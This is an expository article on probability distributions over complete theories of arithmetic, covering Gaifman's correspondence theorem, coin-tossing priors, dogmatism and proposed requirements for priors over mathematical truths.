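# Prior probabilities over complete mathematical theories

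## What is a probability distribution over complete theories?

A probability distribution over complete theories spreads a total probability of 1 over all the complete theories in a formal language. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences that settles whether each sentence of the language is true or false. The probability of a sentence is the total probability of the complete theories that contain it. These distributions are a topic in mathematical logic and the theory of subjective probability because the usual axioms of arithmetic leave some questions about the whole numbers undecided, and a person who accepts the axioms can still consider some answers to those questions more likely than others.

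According to Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap started the first programme to define probabilities on formal sentences. His languages had names, finitely many one-place predicates such as "is red", and no way to say "all" or "some". Haim Gaifman's work in the 1960s allowed full first-order languages and arbitrary probabilities. Later authors cite his *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) for the subject's central theorem.

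### Sentences, proofs and models

A first-order language has variables, the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if, then), the quantifiers ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there exists), and a few symbols specific to its subject. For arithmetic, these are 0, the successor function (which takes each number to the next), + and ×. A sentence is a formula with no free variables. "Every number is even or odd" is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because its truth depends on the value of x. Sentences are finite strings of symbols, so we can list them all as φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on.

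A proof from a set of axioms is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by rules that a program can check. A set of sentences is consistent if no proof from it ends in a contradiction. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every inconsistent set has a finite inconsistent subset. Logicians call this compactness.

A model of a set of axioms is a collection of objects, together with a meaning for each symbol, that makes all the axioms true. Kurt Gödel showed in 1929 that a sentence can be proved from a set of axioms exactly when it is true in all their models. It follows that every consistent set of sentences has a model. A complete theory is a consistent set of sentences, closed under proof, that contains each sentence or its negation. The sentences true in any one model form a complete theory. For example, the sentences true of the numbers 0,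 1, 2, ... form the theory called true arithmetic.

### What the axioms of arithmetic leave open

Robinson arithmetic is a weak theory of the natural numbers with seven axioms: 0 is not a successor, different numbers have different successors, every number except 0 is a successor, and there are two rules for computing sums and two for products. These axioms can prove every correct calculation with particular numbers, such as 2 + 3 = 5, but not that 0 + x = x for all x. Peano arithmetic (PA) adds the missing principle, induction, which says that a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. PA has infinitely many axioms because it has one induction axiom for each formula of the language.

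By Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, as later strengthened, no consistent, computably listable extension of Robinson arithmetic is complete. An extension is computably listable if some program prints its axioms one after another, forever if necessary.

The proof is short if one grants that Robinson arithmetic can verify finite computations. Suppose that T is a complete and consistent extension and that a program lists its axioms. Then a program can also decide whether a sentence belongs to T by searching through proofs from those axioms until it finds a proof of the sentence or its negation, one of which must exist because T is complete. Let H(e) be an arithmetical sentence expressing "program e, run on its own code, outputs 1", chosen so that Robinson arithmetic proves H(e) whenever e does output 1 and refutes it whenever e halts with any other output. Let d be a program that, given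 e, outputs 0 if H(e) is in T and 1 if it is not. Suppose d runs on its own code. If it outputs 1, then H(d) is provable and so belongs to T, but then d should have output 0. If it outputs 0, then H(d) is refutable and so is not in T, but then d should have output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so no such T exists.

Therefore, no finite number of extra axioms will make PA complete, and no program can list the sentences of any complete theory that extends it.

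The standard example of an open sentence is Con(PA), which expresses that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, PA does not prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. Nor does it prove the negation, because the ordinary numbers are a model of PA in which Con(PA) is true. Some complete extensions of PA therefore contain Con(PA) and others contain ¬Con(PA). A model of an extension that contains ¬Con(PA) has an object that satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of a contradiction from PA", though none of 0, 1, 2, ... does. This object is larger than all the ordinary numbers, and logicians call it nonstandard.

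### Coherent distributions

Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, define coherence relative to a base theory, the axioms that one takes as certain from the start. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent if

- P(φ) = 1 whenever φ is a theorem of the base theory, and
- P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever ¬(φ ∧ ψ) is a theorem of the base theory.

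The other familiar rules follow. Since φ and ¬φ exclude each other and φ ∨ ¬φ is a theorem, P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1, so a refutable sentence gets probability 0. If φ → ψ is a theorem, then φ and ¬ψ exclude each other, so P(φ ∨ ¬ψ) = P(φ) + 1 − P(ψ). This cannot exceed 1, so P(φ) ≤ P(ψ). Provably equivalent sentences are therefore equally probable, since each implies the other. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016), an expository post, starts from a different set of axioms, including P(φ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), which will be useful shortly.

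A distribution that is coherent relative to PA must give probability 1 to every theorem of PA. These theorems include the correct value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, which nobody knows, because a finite calculation determines each digit. Only sentences that the base theory does not decide can have probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge of a reasoner who has been able to think forever. No program can compute such a distribution for a theory like PA.

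A toy case shows how such a distribution is built. Take a language with two atomic sentences, A and B, no quantifiers and no axioms beyond logic. A complete theory in this language amounts to a choice of truth values for A and B, so there are four. Give them weights that add to 1:

| Complete theory | Weight | A ∨ B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 0.4 | true | true |
| A true, B false | 0.3 | true | false |
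| A false, B true | 0.2 | true | true |
| A false, B false | 0.1 | false | true |

The probability of a sentence is the sum of the weights of the rows where it is true, so P(A) = 0.7, P(B) = 0.6, P(A ∨ B) = 0.9 and P(A → B) = 0.7. Conversely, every coherent P comes from a weighting of the rows. Every sentence is equivalent to a disjunction of the rows that make it true, and the rows exclude one another, so by the additivity rule its probability is the sum of the probabilities of those rows. Each coherent distribution therefore corresponds to exactly one weighting of the four complete theories, and each weighting to exactly one coherent distribution.

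The probabilities of the atoms alone are not enough to specify a distribution, because in general no formula computes the probability of a conjunction from the probabilities of its parts. If θ has probability 1/2, so does ¬θ, yet θ ∧ θ has probability 1/2 and θ ∧ ¬θ has probability 0. *Logical perspectives on the foundations of probability* (Hosni and Landes, 2023) gives the bounds that Maurice Fréchet found in 1935. If P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, these bounds imply only that P(A ∧ B) is between 0.3 and 0.6. Truth values do combine by formula, and an assignment of truth values is a coherent distribution that takes only the values 0 and 1. A complete theory is also a coherent distribution of this kind.

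### Gaifman's correspondence theorem

Gaifman's theorem extends the toy case to languages with infinitely many sentences. For every coherent distribution P there is exactly one probability measure m on the complete theories extending the base theory such that, for every sentence φ,

P(φ) = m(the set of complete theories that contain φ).

Conversely, every such measure defines a coherent P by the same equation. This direction is easy to prove because all the theories in question contain the theorems of the base theory, and no consistent theory contains two sentences that exclude each other.

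The complete theories that extend the base theory can be represented as infinite paths through a binary tree. The first fork settles φ₁, with one branch for φ₁ and one for ¬φ₁, the second fork settles φ₂, and so on through the list of sentences. Every node whose choices contradict the base theory is removed. Each remaining node has a remaining child, because if neither φ nor ¬φ could be consistently added, the choices made so far would already contradict the base theory. A path can therefore always be continued, and an infinite path settles every sentence. Each finite part of an infinite path is consistent with the base theory, so by compactness the whole path is too, and it is a complete theory extending the base theory. Conversely, every complete theory that extends the base theory is one of these paths, since none of its choices are removed.

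The root of the tree has probability 1, and every other node has the probability of the conjunction of its choices. By the axiom quoted from Yuan, a node's probability is the sum of its two children's probabilities, and the pruned nodes have probability 0. If A and B are the first two sentences, the weights in the table give the node for A a probability of 0.7, which is split between its children as 0.4 and 0.3. The tree ends there in the toy case. In arithmetic, every node consistent with Robinson arithmetic forks again further down, by Gödel's theorem, so the tree never ends.

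The last step is to extend the probabilities from finite nodes to sets of infinite paths, where some probability might be lost in the limit. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) proves a version of the theorem for higher-order logic, where variables can also range over functions, and its argument that no probability is lost works here too. Take sentences χ₁, χ₂, ..., each implying the one before, and suppose that no complete theory contains them all. Then together they contradict the base theory. By compactness, finitely many of them already do, so the last of those contradicts it alone and has probability 0. Therefore, if no complete theory satisfies every condition in such a sequence, the probability reaches 0 at some finite stage. This is the condition that Carathéodory's extension theorem, a standard result of measure theory, needs to extend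 the node weights to a unique measure on sets of paths.

*Inductive Coherence* uses the theorem to interpret a coherent distribution as a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to assign truth values. *Logical Induction* (2016) studies an algorithm that revises its probabilities as proofs come in. The paper checks that the limiting probabilities satisfy three simple conditions, and the theorem then gives a measure on complete theories without further work.

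Yuan states the theorem for models, whereas the version above uses complete theories. A complete theory is a set of sentences, and a model is a structure that makes them true. One theory can have many models. For example, true arithmetic has a model with an element larger than every ordinary number. To show this, we add a new constant c and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The ordinary numbers satisfy any finite selection of these axioms if c stands for a large enough number, so by compactness true arithmetic and all the new axioms have a model together. The same arithmetical sentences are true in this model as in the ordinary numbers. Since P assigns values only to sentences, it cannot divide probability between the two structures. A distribution on models determines one on complete theories, and any additional information it contains has no effect on the probability of any sentence.

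### Conditioning on a new axiom

Someone who accepts a further sentence ψ replaces P(φ) with the conditional probability P(φ | ψ) = P(φ ∧ ψ) / P(ψ), which is defined only if P(ψ) is positive. This removes every complete theory that contains ¬ψ and scales up the weights of the others so that they again add to 1. In the toy case, accepting A ∨ B removes the last row and divides the remaining weights by 0.9, so the probability of A rises from 0.7 to about 0.78. The new distribution is coherent relative to the base theory with ψ added.

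Yuan's example is a person who starts with PA and then comes to believe that PA is consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior gives probability 0.6 to Con(PA) and 0.3 to the stronger sentence that PA plus Con(PA) is consistent. After conditioning on Con(PA), the stronger sentence has probability 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. It is still open because Gödel's second theorem applies to PA plus Con(PA) just as it does to PA.

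Adopting PA over Robinson arithmetic is harder, since it means accepting infinitely many induction axioms, and no single sentence is equivalent to all of them. One can condition on the first n axioms and let n grow. If the probability that the first n all hold tends to a positive number, the conditional probabilities converge, and their limits form a coherent distribution relative to PA. If it tends to 0, so do the denominators of the conditional probabilities, which then need not converge.

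A sentence, an infinite list of axioms or a single complete theory can have probability zero, and how much this matters depends on which it is. If a sentence φ has probability 0, it keeps that probability for every possible ψ, because P(φ ∧ ψ) is no larger than P(φ) and so the fraction above is 0. When the sentence is consistent, Gaifman and Snir call this dogmatism, "an a priori commitment that no evidence can alter".

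An infinite list of axioms can have probability 0 even if every finite part of it has positive probability. If each induction axiom had probability 0.9 given the ones before it, the first hundred together would have a probability of about 0.00003, and the whole list would have probability 0. A person with this prior is certain that some induction axiom is false but gives each one a positive probability. This cannot happen with finitely many axioms, because their conjunction is a sentence, but PA is not equivalent to any finite list.

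Most individual complete theories must have probability 0. For any n, at most n of them can have probability 1/n or more, so at most countably many can have positive probability. But the tree keeps forking along every path, so it has uncountably many paths, each of which is a complete theory. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because no program can list a complete extension of Robinson arithmetic, so nobody will ever be able to adopt one as a set of axioms.

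### What "weak" asks of a prior

Coherence alone excludes very little. Putting all the probability on true arithmetic is coherent relative to PA, and so is putting it all on some complete theory that contains ¬Con(PA). A prior is a distribution held before any evidence or further axiom comes in, and neither of these would suit someone who has accepted only PA. A weak prior adds as few assumptions as possible to the base theory. If the base theory is PA, a weak prior must give positive probability to both Con(PA) and ¬Con(PA).

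One objection to giving the negation of Con(PA) positive probability is that nearly all mathematicians believe Con(PA) is true. Gaifman and Snir's framework avoids the problem because all its possible worlds share the ordinary numbers, so every purely arithmetical sentence gets probability 0 or 1, and only empirical matters, such as the result of a coin's thirteenth toss, are uncertain. But this presupposes the answer to every question of arithmetic, and a prior over complete theories is meant for someone who wants to weigh those questions. Belief in Con(PA) also rests on more than PA, usually on the conviction that its axioms are true of the numbers. A weak prior does not build in that conviction, but a person can add it by conditioning. The weak prior has an odd-looking feature. For each particular number n, it is a theorem that n does not code a proof of a contradiction from PA, so each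 of these sentences has probability 1, yet the general statement has probability less than 1. The Gaifman condition, which some authors also require, forbids this.

A weak prior cannot give every open sentence probability 1/2. If all four combinations of truth values for A and B are consistent with the base theory, then A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬B and ¬A ∧ B are all open and mutually exclusive, and their probabilities would add up to 3/2. Some open sentences must therefore get lower probabilities than others. One way to define weakness exactly is to set a positive minimum probability for every consistent sentence, with lower minimums for longer sentences. How weak a prior has to be also depends on the base theory. If the base theory is Robinson arithmetic rather than PA, the induction axioms are also open, and the prior has to give positive probability to all of them being true together.

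## Why is it so easy to give complete theories probability zero?

If the base theory is Robinson arithmetic, a weak prior has to give PA positive probability. The simplest ways of building a prior do not guarantee this. They all use coin tosses to decide which sentences are true, but handle contradictions differently.

### A coin for every sentence

A truth assignment gives each sentence in the list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... the value true or false, so we can write the assignment as an infinite sequence of 1s and 0s. *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* (2022) identifies theories of arithmetic with such sequences. Suppose we choose each term with a separate fair coin flip.

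Suppose we assign each sentence a truth value by an independent fair coin toss. In a complete theory, φ and ¬φ have opposite values, and two tosses give opposite values with probability 1/2. Every sentence belongs to exactly one pair φ, ¬φ in which φ starts with an even number of negation signs (possibly none), so these pairs do not overlap and their tosses are independent. The probability that n pairs all get opposite values is therefore (1/2)ⁿ, which is 1/1024 for ten pairs and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a hundred. A complete theory requires opposite values in every pair, so the probability that the tosses produce any complete theory at all is at most (1/2)ⁿ for every n, and is therefore 0.

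Biased coins do not help. The sentences θ, θ ∧ θ, θ ∧ θ ∧ θ and so on are provably equivalent, so a coherent distribution gives them all the same probability p. If independent coins with that bias decide them, the first n agree with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to 0 unless p is 0 or 1. With p = 0.9, fifty of these sentences agree with a probability of only about 0.005. This happens because the tosses are independent, while the truth values of logically related sentences depend on each other.

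We cannot fix this by conditioning on the assignment being a complete theory, because the formula for conditional probability would then divide 0 by 0. *Randomness below complete theories of arithmetic* describes the complete extensions of PA as an effectively closed set of sequences. This means that if a sequence is not such an extension, a program that reads its terms one at a time will detect this after finitely many terms, when the values read so far contradict PA. The probability of the set is therefore the limit of the probabilities of passing the first n checks, and this limit is 0.

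We could instead condition on a weaker event that has positive probability, such as the event that no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols, and let n grow. The conditional probabilities are then well defined for every n, but the definition doesn't guarantee that they converge.

### Tossing only for undecided sentences

A better method is to go through the list in order and toss a coin only when the base theory and the earlier choices neither prove nor refute a sentence. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, describe a version without coins, which logicians call the Lindenbaum construction. It accepts each sentence unless the base theory and the earlier choices refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. The result is a single complete theory. Used as a prior, it gives every sentence probability 0 or 1, so conditioning can never change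 it.

With coins, the rule for each sentence φₙ is as follows:

- If the base theory and the choices so far prove φₙ, accept it.
- If they refute φₙ, accept ¬φₙ.
- Otherwise, toss a fair coin to choose between φₙ and ¬φₙ.

No program can follow this rule in arithmetic, because no program can always tell whether a sentence is provable. But the rule still defines a distribution over complete theories, since each run follows an infinite path through the previous section's tree and so produces a complete theory. If P(φ) is the probability that this theory contains φ, then P is coherent by the easy direction of Gaifman's theorem. The rule splits a node's probability equally if the node has two children, and gives all of it to the child if the node has only one.

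This prior is also non-dogmatic. If φₙ is consistent with the base theory, then it belongs to some complete theory. That theory's first n choices take at most n tosses, so φₙ has probability at least (1/2)ⁿ.

However, the probabilities depend on the order of the list. Take the toy language with two atomic sentences A and B, and compare two lists:

| Complete theory | List starts A, B, A ∧ B | List starts A ∧ B, A, B |
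|---|---|---|
| A true, B true | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| A true, B false | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| A false, B true | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| A false, B false | 1/4 | 1/8 |

If A and B come first on the list, their tosses settle A ∧ B, which has probability 1/4. If the order is instead A ∧ B, A, B, then A ∧ B gets its own toss and has probability 1/2. This order also gives A a probability of 3/4 and B a probability of 5/8, although A and B differ only in their places on the list.

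In arithmetic, the order of the list can push the probability of any open sentence ψ as close to 0 or 1 as we like. By Gödel's theorem, the base theory together with ¬ψ leaves some sentence α₁ open, adding α₁ leaves some α₂ open, and so on. A list can then start with the nine sentences ψ ∨ α₁, ψ ∨ (α₁ ∧ α₂), …, ψ ∨ (α₁ ∧ … ∧ α₉), followed by ψ. Each of the nine follows from ψ, so rejecting any of them refutes ψ. If the tosses accept all nine, ψ is still open and needs a tenth toss. Its probability is therefore 1/1024, but it would have been 1/2 if ψ had come first on the list. Using ¬ψ in place of ψ gives ψ a probability of 1023/1024. Two people working over PA could therefore give Con(PA) probabilities near 0 and near 1 because they ordered their lists differently.

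### Why the tosses never finish

In the toy language, at most three tosses determine a complete theory, so each of its four theories has positive probability. In arithmetic the tosses never end, because every node of the tree that is consistent with Robinson arithmetic has another fork below it. A particular complete theory results only if infinitely many tosses all match it, which has probability 0. Every completion of Robinson arithmetic, including true arithmetic, therefore has probability 0, whatever the order of the list.

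Whether a complete theory gets probability 0 depends on the base theory. Suppose we keep the language of arithmetic but assume only logic. The sentence ∀x∀y x = y, which means that there is only one object, is then consistent. It also settles every other sentence, because 0, successor, + and × can each be interpreted in only one way when there is one object. The complete theory it determines therefore has positive probability on every list, while true arithmetic still has probability 0.

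PA is not complete, so its probability is the total probability of all the complete theories that contain its axioms. This total could be positive even though each theory has probability 0. Whether it is positive depends partly on the theorem that no consistent finite set of sentences in the language of arithmetic implies all of PA.

To see why, suppose there were such a set, and let σ be the conjunction of its sentences. Mercier and colleagues mention the well-known fact that, for any fixed limit on how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate, PA can define truth for the sentences within that limit. Logicians can also rearrange any proof from σ so that none of its lines is much more complex than σ. Assuming σ, we can then show in PA, by induction, that every line of such a proof is true, so no proof from σ ends in a contradiction. PA and σ together therefore prove that σ is consistent.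 But by supposition σ implies all of PA, so σ alone proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

So after any finite number of tosses whose results are consistent with PA, some induction axiom is still neither proved nor refuted. Consider a list that puts a run of induction axioms after each sentence that is not one. The tosses before a run have only finitely many possible outcomes, so a long enough run will contain an undecided axiom for each outcome that is consistent with PA. The toss for the first undecided axiom in a run rejects it with probability 1/2, and the resulting theory then cannot contain PA. The choices remain consistent with PA through r runs with probability at most (1/2)ʳ, so PA has probability 0 on this list.

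This does not hold for every list. The nine extra sentences can also protect an induction axiom. If ψ is the negation of the axiom, the tosses reject the axiom with probability 1/1024 instead of 1/2. Someone who knows PA could use extra sentences that PA leaves open to write a list that, in every branch, protects the axioms that bear on each sentence before that sentence comes up. If the risks at successive stages are at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, they total at most 1/2, so PA keeps a probability of at least 1/2. For a list ordered by length, the theorem about finite sets shows that PA can still be lost after any number of steps, but it does not settle whether PA's probability falls to 0. A prior that gives PA positive probability only because its author arranged the list to do so is not much use to someone who has yet to discover PA.

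Whether a theory gets probability zero also depends on the language it is written in. In the higher-order logic of Hutter and colleagues, variables can range over properties of numbers, so induction is a single sentence about all properties. They point out that finitely many axioms are equivalent to one sentence, so a prior that gives every satisfiable sentence positive probability does the same for any satisfiable theory with finitely many axioms. In that logic, coin tossing gives Peano's axioms positive probability on every list. PA is difficult because it has to replace the single sentence about all properties with infinitely many sentences about particular formulas.

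### Random truth assignments on finite sets

We can remove the dependence on order by considering many sentences at once. We take a finite set S of sentences, list every way of assigning true or false to them, discard the assignments that contradict the base theory, and give the rest equal probabilities. This is the same as tossing a fair coin for every sentence in S and starting again whenever the result is inconsistent. Since S is finite, the chance of a consistent result is positive, so conditioning on consistency doesn't involve dividing by 0.

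For a theory like PA, a program can approximate this arbitrarily well by discarding the assignments that the first N theorems refute. For a fixed S, the probabilities stop changing once N is large enough, because S has only finitely many assignments and each inconsistent one contradicts some theorem. The program cannot determine when N is large enough, but the limit exists.

The problem appears when S grows. Let A, B and C be atomic sentences with no axioms connecting them:

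| Sentences in S | Consistent assignments | P(A) | P(A ∧ B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | 2 | not in S | 1/2 |
| A, A ∧ B | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| A, B, A ∧ B | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| A, A ∧ B, A ∧ C | 5 | 4/5 | 2/5 |

In the last row, A has a high probability because S contains two conjunctions that are undecided only if A is true. If A is true, B and C can vary, which gives four assignments. If A is false, both conjunctions are false, which gives only one. The method counts assignments, so the result depends on how much of S is left undecided in each case.

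Paul Christiano objected that the result is very sensitive to the choice of S and does not converge to any limit. For example, take a language with infinitely many atomic sentences, and suppose that S contains A and n conjunctions of the form A ∧ B, each with a new atomic sentence in place of B. Then the probability of A is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), which is 1024/1025 for n = 10. If we add m conjunctions of the form ¬A ∧ C, also with new atomic sentences, the probability becomes 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 2ᵐ), which is 1/1025 for m = 20. Adding more conjunctions of the first kind brings it back up. Enough new conjunctions can outweigh whatever S already contained, so we can keep alternating forever, adding every other sentence of the language along the way, and the probability of A will keep swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

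So no single limit holds for every way of enlarging S. A particular sequence of sets, such as all sentences of at most ℓ symbols, may still have a limit as ℓ grows. But any such limit could depend on the notation, because the notation determines which sentences are short and therefore which possibilities S divides most finely.

In *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn reports on work that he, Christiano and others did at a workshop in December 2013. He considers a mathematician who can hold only some of the sentences of a language in mind, and requires that the mathematician's prior tend to a coherent limit as more sentences are added, with the same limit whatever order they arrive in. Weighting truth assignments equally fails because there may be no limit. Tossing coins down a list of sentences always gives a limit, since each sentence keeps its probability once the list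 has reached it, but a different list can give a different limit.

### Which zeros do harm?

Most completions of PA must have probability 0 in any distribution, by the counting argument in the previous section. This causes few problems. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, each particular infinite sequence of heads and tails has probability 0, but one of them will occur.

Suppose the base theory is PA, the prior comes from tossing coins down a list of sentences, and the correct complete theory is T. If a person learns the sentences of T in the order of the list, each has a conditional probability of 1/2 or 1 given the earlier ones. The person therefore always conditions on something with positive probability, so any finite part of T can become certain. The claim that all of T is correct still has probability 0, but no single sentence of the language expresses that claim, because no sentence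 together with PA implies all of T.

Probability 0 is hardest to accept for true arithmetic, which many people regard as the correct theory. A prior that gives it probability 0 must give probability 1 to the claim that at least one sentence has a different truth value from the one it has for the ordinary numbers, even though it may not give probability 1 to any particular false sentence. It is easy to define a prior that gives true arithmetic probability 1/10, but no computable prior can give positive probability to any completion of PA.

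Putting positive probability on single complete theories can also give consistent sentences probability 0, which is worse. Mercier and colleagues give finitely many complete theories positive weights that add to 1, which produces a prior that conditioning can change. But each complete theory contains at most one of any set of mutually exclusive sentences, so m theories must miss at least one of any m + 1 such sentences. Arithmetic has infinitely many open sentences that exclude one another, so the mixture always gives some consistent sentence probability 0. The mixture is therefore too dogmatic to serve as a weak prior, though this is not an objection to their argument, which is about how complicated the definition of a prior has to be.

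An infinite mixture can avoid dogmatism. Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a model, choose a model for each, and give the model chosen for the i-th sentence a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights (1/2, 1/6, 1/12, ...) add up to 1 because 1/(i(i + 1)) = 1/i − 1/(i + 1). Each consistent sentence gets at least the weight of the model chosen for it, so none gets probability 0, even though all the probability rests on countably many complete theories.

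If we apply the same recipe to the first-order language of arithmetic, the probability of PA depends almost entirely on which models we choose. Suppose that the first sentence on the list is 0 = 0. If we choose the ordinary numbers as its model, PA has a probability of at least 1/2. But no consistent sentence implies all of PA, so we could instead choose, for every sentence on the list, a model in which some induction axiom fails. The prior would then give PA probability 0, even though it is non-dogmatic about sentences, meaning that it gives every consistent sentence positive probability.

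If a prior gives a sentence probability 0, no evidence with positive probability can raise it. This is the dogmatism described earlier, and it is a serious defect when it affects ordinary universal claims, as it can when a prior maximises entropy. The same is true of the axioms of PA taken together.

In the list with runs of induction axioms, each axiom that is still undecided when it comes up has probability exactly 1/2 given all the earlier choices. A person who has accepted a thousand induction axioms in this way is no more confident about the next undecided one than about the first.

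Now suppose that the person sets aside a tenth of the probability for a distribution in which PA is certain, and leaves the other nine tenths to the coin tosses. After ten undecided axioms have turned out true, the coin-tossing part has shrunk by a factor of at least 1024, while the PA part has lost nothing. The probability of PA is then at least

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/1024) ≈ 0.991.

If the person had set aside only a millionth, thirty such axioms would raise the probability of PA above 0.999. Any positive share would work, and its size affects only how many axioms are needed. The person must know which theory to favour to set the share aside, but could give a positive share to every theory whose axioms a program can list, because there are only countably many programs.

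## Which properties should a prior over mathematical truths have?

Coherence excludes so few priors that several authors have proposed further requirements. According to *Logical Induction*, it is unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so researchers usually list the properties a good reasoner should have and then study how these properties relate to each other.

### Hahn's four requirements

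A short list came out of the December 2013 workshop, which was run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The beliefs of Hahn's mathematician, who can hold only a set S of sentences in mind, have to be coherent only within S. For example, two equivalent sentences must have the same probability only if someone could write out a proof of their equivalence using sentences in S. The mathematician can therefore be certain of the axioms of PA and still be unsure of a theorem whose proofs all go through sentences outside S. The participants settled on roughly four requirements:

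- A program can calculate the prior from S, and can quickly approximate the result of conditioning on a new axiom.
- As S grows to include the whole language, the probabilities tend to a coherent limit, which does not depend on the order in which sentences join S.
- Every sentence of length n has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ, unless coherence forces its probability to be 0.
- After conditioning on a statement such as "90% of φ(0), φ(1), ..., φ(N) are true", each of these sentences has a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence requires something else.

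The requirement about computation is there because the mathematician has to update the prior whenever a new axiom comes in. The requirement about order rules out the previous section's method of going down a list and tossing coins. Hahn sets the minimum of 2⁻ⁿ so that the prior remains "reasonably eclectic" and does not give a negligible probability to a statement that might turn out to be true.

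Coherence already gives part of the requirement about frequencies. If exactly 90% of the N + 1 sentences are true, the expected number of true ones is 0.9 × (N + 1). This is also the sum of their probabilities, so the average probability is 0.9 under every coherent prior. The requirement adds that each probability should be close to the average. Hahn calls this requirement subtle and difficult to formalise, and says that most of the workshop's discussion was about how to state it precisely. One difficulty is deciding when an exception is justified. A provable φ(3) must have probability 1, but a φ(3) that follows from a plausible conjecture might also reasonably have a probability above 0.9.

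### A minimum probability for every consistent sentence

The minimum of 2⁻ⁿ only makes sense with a suitable measure of length. Suppose we add a new constant c to arithmetic and write each number as a single symbol. The sentences c = 0, c = 1, c = 2 and so on are then all three symbols long, and at most one of them can be true. If each had probability at least 2⁻³, any nine of them would have a total probability above 1.

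We can avoid this by writing sentences in binary so that no sentence's code is the beginning of another's. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, the first n tosses match a given n-bit code with probability 2⁻ⁿ. No sequence of tosses can begin with two different codes, so the probabilities of all the codes add up to at most 1. The sentence weight μ(φ) is 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of φ's code.

We can now construct a prior that gives every consistent sentence at least its weight:

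- For each sentence φ that is consistent with the base theory, choose one complete theory that extends the base theory and contains φ. The Lindenbaum construction produces one if we start it with φ.
- Give the chosen theory the weight μ(φ). If we choose the same theory for several sentences, add their weights.
- Spread the remaining probability r over complete theories in any way we like, for example by tossing coins down a list of sentences. There is always something left, because refutable sentences such as 0 ≠ 0 also have positive weights, which we have not used.

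The weights now add up to 1, so they define a coherent distribution. The theory chosen for φ contains φ and has weight at least μ(φ), so P(φ) ≥ μ(φ). This is Hutter and colleagues' method of choosing a model for each sentence, except that the weights depend on length instead of position in a list.

The new weights μ guarantee a much higher minimum probability. In a list ordered by length, a sentence with a 10-bit code could be as late as the thousandth place. Its guaranteed minimum probability is about 0.001 with the weights μ, about 0.000001 with the weights 1/(i(i + 1)), and only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, with coin tosses down the list.

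Realistic sentences have longer codes, so their minimums are also very small, about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ for a 200-bit sentence. But evidence can overcome this fairly quickly. Suppose φ predicts the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, and that if φ is false, each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, whatever the earlier answers. Each correct prediction then doubles the odds of φ, so 210 correct predictions raise its probability from 2⁻²⁰⁰ to more than 0.999.

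A weaker minimum also holds after conditioning. If φ ∧ ψ is consistent with the base theory, then P(φ | ψ) is at least P(φ ∧ ψ), which is at least 2 to the power of minus the length of φ ∧ ψ. Learning ψ therefore lowers the minimum for every sentence still consistent with the base theory and ψ by at most a fixed factor that depends on the length of ψ.

A weakness of the requirement is that it depends on notation. If we use eight bits per symbol instead of four, the minimum for a 25-symbol sentence falls from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰. Even for a fixed notation, the requirement leaves most of the prior undetermined, because the proof works for any choice of complete theories.

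The prior in the proof gives positive probability to single complete theories. Whether a prior does this has nothing to do with whether it is non-dogmatic, and all four combinations are possible when the base theory is Robinson arithmetic:

| Prior | Does every consistent sentence have positive probability? | Does any single complete theory have positive probability? |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses down a list | yes | no |
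| Chosen theories with weights μ | yes | yes |
| Coin tosses, conditioned on Con(PA) | no, ¬Con(PA) has probability 0 | no |
| True arithmetic with probability 1 | no | yes |

A prior can also meet the minimum of 2⁻ⁿ while giving every complete theory probability 0. We can add φ to the base theory and decide the other sentences by coin tosses, instead of choosing one complete theory for φ. This spreads the weight μ(φ) over uncountably many complete theories that contain φ, none of which gets a positive share.

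### Non-dogmatism for sentences and for infinite theories

The minimum of 2⁻ⁿ is a stronger version of an older requirement, non-dogmatism. *Logical Induction* traces non-dogmatism about logical claims to Carnap and compares it with Cromwell's law, the statistician Dennis Lindley's name for the rule that one should avoid probabilities of 0 and 1 except for logical truths and falsehoods. Hutter and colleagues base non-dogmatism on the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot's principle that an event of probability zero will not happen if someone has singled it out in advance. Anyone who thinks a sentence could be true should therefore give it positive probability.

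Cournot's principle applies only to events picked out in advance, so some events can harmlessly have probability zero. For example, nobody picks out an infinite sequence of coin tosses before it occurs. But anyone can write down a sentence before learning whether it is true, and a short program can print the axioms of PA. The principle therefore seems to support giving positive probability to PA as a whole, not just to each of its axioms. It might even support giving positive probability to true arithmetic, which people can describe although no program can list it.

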